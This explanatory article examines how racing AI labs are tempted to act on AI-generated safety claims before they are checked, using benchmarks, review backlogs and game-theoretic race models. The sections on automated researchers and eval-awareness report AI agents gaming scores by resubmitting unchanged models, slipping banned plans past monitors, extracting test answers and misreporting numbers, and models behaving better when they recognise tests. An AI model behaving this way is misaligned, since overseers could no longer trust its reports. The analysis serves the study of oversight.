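# How competition between AI labs rewards acting on AI-generated safety claims before they are checked

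## What does it mean to act on an unvalidated safety claim?

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before it trains such a model further, uses it or sells access to it, the lab has to judge whether the model is safe enough. It bases that judgement on test results, studies of how the model behaves, and experiments with training methods meant to improve its behaviour. AI systems now do a growing part of this research. Automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose, run and report experiments meant to make models safer, can produce findings faster than people can check them. A lab that receives such a finding can use it at once or wait until someone has checked it. Its competitors face the same choice, and none of them wants to fall behind.

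### What labs decide on safety evidence

The earliest decision is whether to continue training. Developers train modern models at length with reinforcement learning (RL), rewarding them for good results on tasks, and a model can become capable enough to do damage well before training ends. In the summer of 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI stopped RL training on its latest models for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI delayed its largest planned run for longer, while smaller runs provided more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before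 continuing any frontier RL run.

The next step is use inside the company, where staff and automated agents may work with a model long before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this internal deployment as a separate stage, with its own alignment tests and close monitoring. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) works with developers on testing, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

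Most people think of acting on a safety claim as releasing a model to the public. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. An internal group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. So the people who weigh the safety evidence are also responsible for the company's commercial position.

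Finally, a lab can relax a safeguard it already has. Safeguards cost money. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. A finding that a model has stopped deceiving people would be worth a good deal to a company paying that bill. Competition can also be an explicit reason to relax a safeguard. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a provision in OpenAI's framework that allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

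### Safety claims and validation

Each of these decisions depends on safety claims, which are statements that a model, training method or safeguard keeps some risk below a stated level. Labs often leave the level vague, but they need one to decide whether to go ahead, since knowing that something is "safer than before" isn't enough.

Older industries put such claims together in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and aviation, carmaking and other fields use it too. AISI reduces a safety case to a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. The argument is easy to overlook, but a table of test scores is only evidence,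 and somebody still has to explain why those scores bear on the harm in question.

Validating a safety claim means checking it independently of whatever produced it. A second team might repeat the experiment, or the lab might run tests it kept hidden from the original researchers, let in outside auditors, or wait to see whether a prediction comes true. For example, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) began evaluating the company's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring in November 2026. Independence matters more than the amount of checking. If a copy of an AI agent reviews that agent's report, the copy may well have the same blind spots.

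An unvalidated safety claim is one that a decision could depend on but that has not been validated. It may still be true. A lab acts on the claim when it relies on it to decide, for example, to start a training run, release a model or switch off a monitor. A lab that goes ahead for other reasons and keeps every safeguard in place may be taking a risk, but it is not acting on the claim.

Good validation may also have to start earlier than labs tend to assume. Feakins and colleagues object that most safety cases for frontier AI cover only the moment of deployment, and amount to arguing that a model is safe because its developer could find nothing wrong with it. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the case.

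### What a benchmark can settle

Some safety claims, such as those about deception, are much easier to validate than others. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to find training methods that would make a small open model less deceptive. Deception meant stating, under pressure, something the model privately knows to be false. The agents tried to raise the model's scores on a public benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. The leading method also beat the untrained model on a second deception benchmark, which the experimenters kept out of the agents' reach and used afterwards.

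A benchmark result can support a claim of the form "this method lowers measured deception". Anyone with the model, the method and the benchmarks can rerun the test. The result could still be a fluke or come from a bad benchmark, but people know how to look for those errors and can do so in a reasonable time.

No benchmark can settle the claim "this model would not deceive us when it mattered". As *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains, nobody can safely place an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and then watch what it does. Researchers have to study proxies instead, such as honesty tests, deliberately flawed models or signals from inside the network, and then judge how far the results carry over. The paper classes this judgement as a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task". It has no clear standard of success, and human opinion about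 it is systematically unreliable, so a human reviewer's approval is weak evidence that the answer is right.

A model may be able to tell a test from real use and behave better in the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists this "eval-awareness" among the issues with the company's fixed tests. OpenAI supplements those tests with monitoring and adversarial audits, but the paper states that each approach has limits.

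Combining the evidence is another difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that a new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). To illustrate with this reference's own numbers, suppose the odds of scheming start out even, and each paper's result is twice as likely from a model that is not scheming as from one that is. If the ten papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on one shared assumption, so that together they provide no more evidence than one paper, it falls only to 33%. Every paper could be correct on its own terms in both cases. The results differ only because of how the papers relate to one another, which a benchmark does not measure.

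The border between the two kinds of claim is not sharp. Chen and colleagues found that methods generalised when tuned on several benchmarks but not when tuned on one, and broader testing presumably narrows the gap between a score and the behaviour it is meant to measure. They also tested their methods in open-ended conversations that an AI auditor invented. But they limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes further in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), arguing that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Westover expects the pressure to continue AI progress to distort whatever judgements people make instead. If that is right, a lab that waits for validation of the larger claim could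 wait a very long time or receive an approval that means little.

Labs mostly get evidence about how a model performs on tests, but they mostly need evidence about how it will behave when nobody is watching. A lab that switches off a monitor because a model did well on a benchmark has concluded from that result that the model will also behave well unobserved.

### Two labs and an eight-week check

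In a hypothetical case, labs A and B have models of about equal ability. At each lab, an automated team reports that it has fixed deception with a new training method, because the model scores far better on the public deception benchmarks after the training. If the fix is real, the lab can use it to train a stronger model and drop some of its expensive monitoring. An independent check takes eight weeks. Outside researchers retrain the model using the reported method, test it in situations the automated team never saw, and look for side effects. At the end, they will know fairly well whether the method lowers measured deception, but much less about whether the model would deceive its developers when it mattered.

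Each lab has three options.

- **Act now.** The lab starts the new training run today and relaxes its monitoring. It may order the check as well, but the answer will arrive after the model has had eight weeks of training and use.
- **Wait.** The lab lets nothing depend on the fix until the check is finished. Other work goes on.
- **Act in part.** The lab takes the steps it could most easily take back. It might begin a smaller run, or use the model internally with all the monitoring left on.

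OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 was closest to the last of these, since the company continued smaller-scale training while its largest run was paused, and let other work resume piece by piece under tighter controls. Acting in part is probably often a reasonable compromise, but how good it is depends on what the lab can reverse. Turning a monitor back on within hours does not undo what a model did while it was off. A lab can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) it has published. A partial step also has no natural size, so a lab under pressure can enlarge it a little every week until it has acted in full.

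### Races and equilibria

If Lab A had no competitors, it would only have to weigh an eight-week delay against the chance that the fix is bad. Lab B complicates the decision because the two labs are in a race, where most of the prize goes to whoever finishes first and taking care slows a lab down. If we ignore partial action, the two labs can end up in four positions.

| | Lab B waits | Lab B acts now |
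|---|---|---|
| **Lab A waits** | Both labs learn whether their fixes work. Neither gains ground. | B gains ground while relying on an unchecked fix. A falls behind. |
| **Lab A acts now** | A gains ground while relying on an unchecked fix. B falls behind. | Neither gains ground. Both rely on unchecked fixes. |

Suppose each lab most prefers to act while the other waits, then for both to wait, then for both to act, and least prefers to wait while the other acts. If Lab B waits, Lab A does better by acting because it pulls ahead. If B acts, A still does better by acting because otherwise it falls behind. The same holds for B, so both act. They end up level with each other, as they would have if both had waited, but without knowing whether their models are safe. Both labs would have preferred the outcome where both waited. Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma.

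The bottom right corner is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. This makes the outcome stable, but not necessarily good. Neither lab is making a mistake given what the other is doing, since a lab that waited alone would lose ground. This reasoning does not account for people outside the two companies, who may bear much of the harm if a fix fails.

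Labs may not be in this position, because the result depends on the order of their preferences, which could be different. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example with two countries racing to build artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. If your country builds it first, the chance of human extinction is 50%. If your rival builds it first, the chance is 60%, and your rival runs the world if people survive. If neither of you rushes, the chance is 10%. You have good reason to rush if your rival does, but if your rival goes slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and the chance to run the world may not be worth that. If it isn't, there are two equilibria, both rushing or both going slowly, and each country wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. This is called a stag hunt, after the story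 of hunters who catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts.

In the example of the two labs, the game becomes a stag hunt if each lab would prefer that both wait rather than act alone. A lab might prefer this because a deceptive model would harm the lab itself, or because eight weeks' lead is not worth much. Carlsmith adds that a party may not believe in the risk, in which case it will rush whatever the others do and would not want an agreement to slow down.

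Much therefore depends on whether a lab would lose its position by waiting. If it would lose little, the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model. Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", where a developer that is ahead uses some of its lead for safety work and stays in front, from dropping out of the race. An eight-week check burns part of a six-month lead, but it may be close to dropping out for a lab that is level with its rival in a market where customers rarely switch back.

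The other question is whether safety claims that no outsider can verify carry any information between rival labs. In a stag hunt, Lab A wants to know whether B is really waiting, and in any race it would like to know whether B's fix really works. B can announce both, but A cannot look inside B's data centre or rerun its experiments. The announcement might be cheap talk, a message that B gives up nothing to send and that A cannot check. If such claims carry no information, each lab has to choose its row of the table while guessing the column.

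## Is AI safety research already produced faster than it can be checked?

AI already produces candidate fixes faster than people can check them. In the example of the two labs, each lab had eight weeks to check one finding, but automated teams can produce many more. The deception experiment by Chen and colleagues was part of a larger study that Anthropic published in August 2026. In that study, AARs wrote up about 1,600 training methods for ten kinds of misbehaviour, which the researchers acknowledge is far more than a person could inspect by rerunning them. But labs don't act on every candidate, and it is harder to say whether checking has also fallen behind for the few findings they base decisions on.

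### Ten failures, 48 hours each

The ten failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (obeying a disguised harmful request) and reward hacking (exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants). For each, Chen and colleagues chose a small open model and three to five public benchmarks. Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped improving. Each agent read a literature survey and the other agents' results, proposed a method, and trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the trained model, the result was posted to a shared forum, and the agent started again.

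The score measures how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closes. A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.85 on a benchmark has closed 0.45 of a possible 0.60, or 75%. The study combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scores zero if there is any benchmark it doesn't improve. It also excluded methods that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods per failure, typically somewhat more than 150. Their best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking.

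Chen and colleagues then tested whether the gains were real. Each failure, such as deception, had a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten benchmarks. The methods that were tested further also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they did better in almost every case under Petri, an open-source AI auditor. Machines can run validation tests like these, so checking claims of this kind can speed up along with research.

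The study also recruited 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, who each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents could learn from every attempt. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

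Some of the published numbers make the difference between the agents and the humans look bigger than it was. Anthropic's summary of the study reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and the humans 20%. The 85% is the average final result of whole runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human proposals, good and bad. The summary also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

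Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. If people add little by proposing ideas for this sort of problem, they could spend the time on validation instead.

### The best of 150 scores

The agents' winning scores are probably too high, because each is the largest of many noisy measurements. As a hypothetical example, suppose 150 methods all truly close 50% of the gap, and random variation shifts each measured score by about 5 points (one standard deviation). Most scores will fall between 45% and 55%, but the highest will average about 63%, even though rerunning that method would give 50% on average.

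Real methods differ in quality, so the winner is usually good as well as lucky. If true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, the top score will be about 30 points above the average method, with about 24 of those points due to quality and 6 to luck. Luck raises the top human score less, because at most seven human ideas competed on any one failure and the study trained each with three random seeds (different random starting conditions).

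A fresh test removes the bias if nobody uses it to pick the winner. Chen and colleagues point out the upward bias. They used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, but they did not use the Petri results to select anything. The evidence that the deception method works is therefore fairly strong, but the 82% figure is inflated by an unknown amount. A lab that acts before the fresh test has only the inflated figure to rely on.

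Some agents exploited the noise deliberately. An AI monitor scanned the record of each of the 1,601 attempts, and the study counted 39 (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model so that random variation might raise its score. One agent, in its reasoning, called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten attempts involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to get a banned plan past the reviewer (some attempts fell into more than one category). One rerun reached the top three for its failure by luck, but no cheating attempt became a reported result.

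The study had several defences against cheating. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and the system froze the text before any results came in so that the agent could not make up a rationale afterwards. One AI monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model, and another checked that the code matched the paper. The operating system kept the held-out test data out of the agents' reach. These defences make a score hard to fake, but they can't show that the score measures the right thing.

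### From small models to production

In an earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

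These agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some abused this by training models with many random seeds and keeping the luckiest. Others extracted the test answers by submitting both possible answers to a question and seeing which raised the score. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each patch.

The methods did not always work in new settings. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked on mathematics and failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then used Anthropic's production training system to test a method on Claude Sonnet 4. The method had previously scored 0.78, but here it produced a gain of only half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they adapted it badly, and they had tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences. Even so, a lab that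 had relied on the earlier score would have seen almost no improvement.

The August study came closer to a useful production result. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent found training data that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released Opus 4.8. But in this study the agent was trying to improve the Petri results, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent test. The study also did not test whether such gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is the training a lab in a race would most want to do next.

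### Failures without a benchmark

An AAR of this kind needs a score to improve. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case. Staff trying out a model trained for very long tasks saw kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not captured, so a model could have passed every test and still had the problem. OpenAI suspended access and built new tests from what it had learned.

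Even a failure that has a benchmark may take a long time to measure. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when testing each one means training a small model for half an hour, but some failures may show up only after a capable model has worked for days.

Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that automation will help capabilities more than alignment. Code can be tested and mathematics problems have right answers, so a model can't fake being good at either. But an alignment researcher has to decide what it means for a system to be aligned, or how it should behave when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

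The August study counts against a strong version of this argument, since ten alignment failures did have usable scores and the agents improved all ten. Chen and colleagues hold a milder version, in which alignment research keeps advancing but perhaps more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. If it does advance more slowly, a lab's models will improve faster than the lab gains reasons to trust them.

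Where no benchmark exists, somebody has to judge the work, and Bowkis and colleagues explain why AI-generated research is likely to be harder to judge than human research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. AI agents also make mistakes that few people would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which lets the model taking it recognize that it is a test. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment, researchers may discover them only after a lab has deployed a dangerous model.

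*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a case from November 2026 in which a researcher tested Anthropic's newest model on tasks that offered a chance to cheat. The automatic graders flagged some solutions, but the model's explanations were so plausible on a quick reading that the graders seemed to have a bug. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. A busier reviewer might have stopped after the quick reading.

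### How a backlog grows

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, AI agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks over the previous six months that would take a person four to eight hours.

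These figures cover all of OpenAI's research, and they measure how long agents run rather than how much they find out. Interventions also don't count as validation, because someone who redirects an agent halfway through a task has helped produce the result and is no longer an independent judge of it. Steering also takes time that the same people could have spent checking. OpenAI warns that it cannot assume safety research will keep pace.

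Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that human code review has become a bottleneck there and that staff working with AI now generate far more ideas than the company can pursue.

Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents, each producing 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand researchers reading full time would get through about 100 million words a day, so the agents would write roughly 10,000 times more than the researchers could read. By the same estimate, that ratio would reach a million in four years if computing power keeps doubling every seven months.

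This calculation probably overstates the problem because it counts words instead of claims, and nobody needs to read everything an agent writes. Thousands of failed experiments may lead to a single claim, and checking that claim can be much easier than finding it. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them.

Suppose *a* claims arrive each week and reviewers finish checking *c* of them. If *a* is larger than *c*, the backlog after *t* weeks is

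B(t) = B(0) + (a − c) × t.

Suppose a lab has five review teams and each check occupies one team for eight weeks, so *c* is 5/8, or 0.625 a week. The lab's automated researchers produce two findings a week that somebody wants to use. Starting from nothing, the backlog grows to about 72 claims in a year, and a new claim will then wait more than two years for its check to begin. With ten teams, the backlog after a year would be 39 claims and the wait about 31 weeks. But if the number of findings then doubled to four a week, the backlog would grow faster than it did with five teams and two findings a week.

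The lab could instead check only the findings it plans to act on. With five teams, it would keep up as long as it acted on fewer than 31% of them. But someone has to decide which findings matter most. Bowkis and colleagues consider giving this job to an AI agent, and point out that the lab would then have to trust the agent's judgement about what to leave out.

Delays can be long even when reviewers keep up on average. In the simplest model of a queue, a single team checks claims that arrive at random, and the checks vary in length. The average time from a claim's arrival to the end of its check is 1/(c − a) weeks, where c is the average number of claims the team can check per week and a is the average number that arrive. If the team can do one check a week and receives 0.9 claims a week, an answer takes ten weeks on average, although the check itself takes only one. Reviewers can answer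 quickly only if they are often idle, and a lab in a race will be tempted to give them other work.

The labs' published figures do not include *a* or *c* for safety claims, so the backlog of claims that matter may still be small. But *a* depends on computing power and *c* mostly on people, so it would be surprising if the backlog stayed small for long.

### When AI does the checking

AI can also check safety research. If an agent can do research for $4 an hour, another agent can presumably review it for about the same price. Labs already use AI reviewers, and how well this works depends on whether the reviewing agent makes the same mistakes as the agent that did the research.

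Suppose a fraction *e* of all claims are false. Of these false claims, a fraction *s* come from blind spots that the researcher and the checkers share, so no checker will ever notice them. Each checker misses any other error with probability *m*, independently of the rest. After *k* checkers, the false claims that survive, as a fraction of all the original claims, come to

e × [s + (1 − s) × mᵏ].

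To apply the formula to this reference's own numbers, suppose that 10 of 100 claims are false and that each checker misses one in ten of the errors outside shared blind spots. If the checkers share no blind spots, one checker leaves one false claim on average, and a second reduces that to 0.1. If half of the errors come from shared blind spots, one checker leaves an average of 5.5 false claims, and a second reduces that only to 5.05. Adding more checkers with the same blind spots can't bring the average below five.

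Copies of one model have the same weights and training data, which Bowkis and colleagues list among the reasons to expect correlated errors. A model from another company is probably a more independent checker, but it has presumably learned from much of the same text. Human reviewers also share biases. The most independent checks are those that depend least on anyone's opinion, such as rerunning the training and scoring the result by a fixed rule on hidden data.

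In the August study, fixed rules scored some benchmarks and AI models graded others. Claude Opus 4.8 was the researcher, the monitor that approved the code and the reviewer that confirmed cases of cheating, so the 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that Claude found in its own work. Using one model for all three roles matters less when the monitor is checking for something concrete, such as benchmark data in the training set. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that this might not be true of future models.

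Anthropic also has evidence that AI review can help. In a retrospective analysis, it found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The engineers who wrote that code had missed those bugs, so Claude must miss somewhat different bugs than they do. However, Claude now writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase, and its success at reviewing human code is only weak evidence of how well it can review its own.

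AI can therefore raise *c* substantially for claims that a rerun or a hidden test can settle. It will help less with judging what the tests mean, because the researcher and the checker may well have learned the same wrong answer.

### Tests that models recognise

Human and AI checkers both depend on tests, and models are getting better at recognising them. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's December 3 news summary, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level in a few months.

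Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal that it is aware of being tested. Lermen cites Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview. In about 1% of audit transcripts, the model mentioned that it was being tested, but probes of its internal activity found signs of this awareness in about 29%.

The effect on checking is easiest to see in test power (β), the probability that a test detects an unsafe system. In peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Adding that sentence barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single artificial task over a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

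The following rough calculation from those rates is this reference's own. Suppose a lab runs the task ten times and fails the model if it cheats even once. At a cheating rate of 34%, β is about 98%. At 7%, β is 52%, and the lab would need 57 runs to get back to 98%. If the model never cheats when it recognises a test, β is zero however many times the lab runs the task.

The bias can also go the other way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and true and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. This may fit with peralice's finding, since the sentence added there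 also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

A test can make a safe model look unsafe or an unsafe model look safe, and the size and direction of the error depend partly on what the model infers the test is about. A second team that repeats the test will probably get the same distorted score, no matter how quickly it works. Researchers have to compare test results with the model's behaviour in real use to find the distortion, and OpenAI has started to do this.

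## Why would racing labs cut checking short, and what does a believed safety claim change?

Even a perfect test takes time, and a lab in a race falls behind while running it. The table for labs A and B showed how both can end up acting on unchecked fixes, but it gave them only two options and took their preferences as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety each competitor gives up and why. The model is very simple, and several later ones extend or challenge it.

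### Trading safety for speed

In the model, *n* labs compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each lab has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each lab then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is *c* − *s*, so any increase in safety lowers the score by the same amount. The lab with the highest score wins.

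The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each lab values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, called enmity, is how much less the lab values a rival's safe success than its own. At *e* = 0 a lab doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

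To apply this to safety claims, we can read *s* as the share of checking that a lab completes before it acts, so 1 − *s* is the share it skips. The paper deals with precautions in general, and applying *s* to checking is this reference's own interpretation. It implies that a lab that wins after skipping every check is certain to cause a disaster. This scale is used for convenience and is not a forecast, although the choice turns out to matter.

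The upper limit on capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with skipping checks. Skipping every check adds one point to a lab's score. If μ is 10, a weak lab can rarely catch a strong one by skipping checks, but if μ is 0.1, skipping checks almost entirely determines who wins. Suppose μ is 1.5. Lab A has a capability of 1.2 and completes 80% of its checks, for a score of 0.4. Lab B has a capability of 0.9 and completes 40%, for a score of 0.5. Lab B wins, and its AI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

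### What the labs know about one another

How much the labs skip depends on what they know. Suppose first that no lab knows anyone's capability, including its own. All labs then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one lab skips a little more checking, by an amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or *se*, so the lab gains ε × se/μ. But its AI is now riskier by ε, which matters to the lab only if it wins, so the cost is ε/n. The labs reach a Nash equilibrium where the gain equals the cost:

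s = μ/(en),

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1.5 and e = 1, two labs each complete 75% of their checks, and the risk of disaster is 25%. Five labs complete only 30%, and the risk is 70%. Skipping a check improves a lab's chances by the same amount however many rivals it has. But with more rivals, the lab is less likely to be the one whose AI is put to the test, so it worries less about the added risk.

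Now suppose each lab knows its own capability, *x*, but not the others'. A strong lab can afford to be careful because it will probably win anyway, while a weak one can hope to win only by skipping checks. In equilibrium, more capable labs still get higher scores, so a lab wins if all its rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Skipping ε more lets it overtake any rival whose capability is higher by less than ε/(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. Setting the gain equal to the added risk, as before, gives e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′), and the solution is

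s = x/(en − e + 1).

With two labs and e = 1, each lab completes a share of its checks equal to half its capability. The winner is the most capable lab, whose capability averages n × μ/(n + 1). The risk of disaster is therefore

1 − (n × μ)/((n + 1)(ne − e + 1)),

provided μ is no larger than ne − e + 1.

In the last case, every lab knows every capability. Let Δ be the leader's advantage over the runner-up. To catch a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to s − Δ, and winning is then worth s − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up is indifferent between the two when s = Δ/e, so the leader can be exactly that safe without provoking a challenge. A leader with a small advantage has to skip nearly everything. Averaging over all possible gaps gives a risk of

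1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ)

when μ is at least *e*. When μ is smaller, the last term drops out.

The risk of disaster with μ = 1.5 and e = 1 is as follows.

| | Two labs | Five labs |
|---|---|---|
| **No lab knows any capability** | 25% | 70% |
| **Each lab knows only its own** | 50% | 75% |
| **Every lab knows all of them** | 52% | 75% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. For two labs, the risk doubles when each learns its own capability. Also learning the other's capability adds almost nothing in this case, but it would matter more if capability were more important. With μ = 3, the formulas give a risk of 15% when each lab knows only its own capability and 30% when each knows both. The risk is higher because a reckless lab that knows only its own capability wins only if all the labs are weak, whereas when capabilities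 are public, the two leaders only have to be close in capability, which is more likely.

Lower enmity can reverse this order. With two labs, μ = 1.5 and enmity e = 0.5, the risk is zero without information, 33% with private information and 30% with public information.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to having no information, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which route would work. Frontier labs presumably have a much better idea of both now. If so, they are no longer close to the no-information case, which is the safest of the three.

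### When openness helps

The danger of public information depends partly on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a rule that leaves room for luck. If two competitors have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(m × k₁)/(exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)).

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a lead improves the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at *m* = 1 and a 65% chance at *m* = 6. As *m* grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win, as in the original model.

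Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information has two opposite effects. Competitors compete less when they learn that they are far apart, since the one behind has little hope of catching up, but they cut corners drastically when they learn that they are close. In the main example, with enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public information is riskier than private information only when *m*, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6. Below that, it makes disaster less likely. When nobody knows even their own capability, the race is always at least as safe as in the private case, so that part of the 2013 result still holds.

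The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The Soviet Union exaggerated its progress, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the United States was far behind. The United States responded by building missiles quickly, and when it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 shows that openness can also be dangerous. It publicly demonstrated the progress of a close rival, and the American satellite programme sped up in response. A few historical cases can't test the model, but they make both effects believable.

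*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier version of the work, considers how decisive an AI race would be (*m*). If progress comes mainly from running known methods with more computing power, the lab with more resources wins fairly reliably, and *m* is high. If progress depends on finding a new idea, *m* is low. Frontier AI development has relied heavily on computing power, which suggests a fairly decisive race, but nobody has measured *m*.

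### A fix that both labs believe

Suppose the automated researchers at labs A and B report a fix for deception, and both labs believe them without waiting for the eight-week check. The following calculation is this reference's own extension of the 2013 model.

Let *g* be the share of the risk from skipped checks that the labs believe the fix removes. A lab that skips 1 − s of its checking used to expect a disaster with probability 1 − s. It now expects one with probability (1 − g)(1 − s). Neither lab knows anyone's capability. If a lab skips ε more, it gains ε × e/μ times the probability that its AI would be safe, which it puts at 1 − (1 − g)(1 − s). The added risk now costs it only ε(1 − g)/n. Setting the two equal gives

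1 − s = 1/(1 − g) − μ/(en),

until the labs skip everything. The results for two labs with μ = 1.5 and e = 1 are below.

| Share of risk the fix is believed to remove (g) | Checking skipped | Risk if the claim is false | Risk if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.10 | 36% | 36% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 58% | 58% | 44% |
| 0.43 | 100% | 100% | 57% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 100% | 40% |
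| 0.75 | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| 0.90 | 100% | 100% | 10% |

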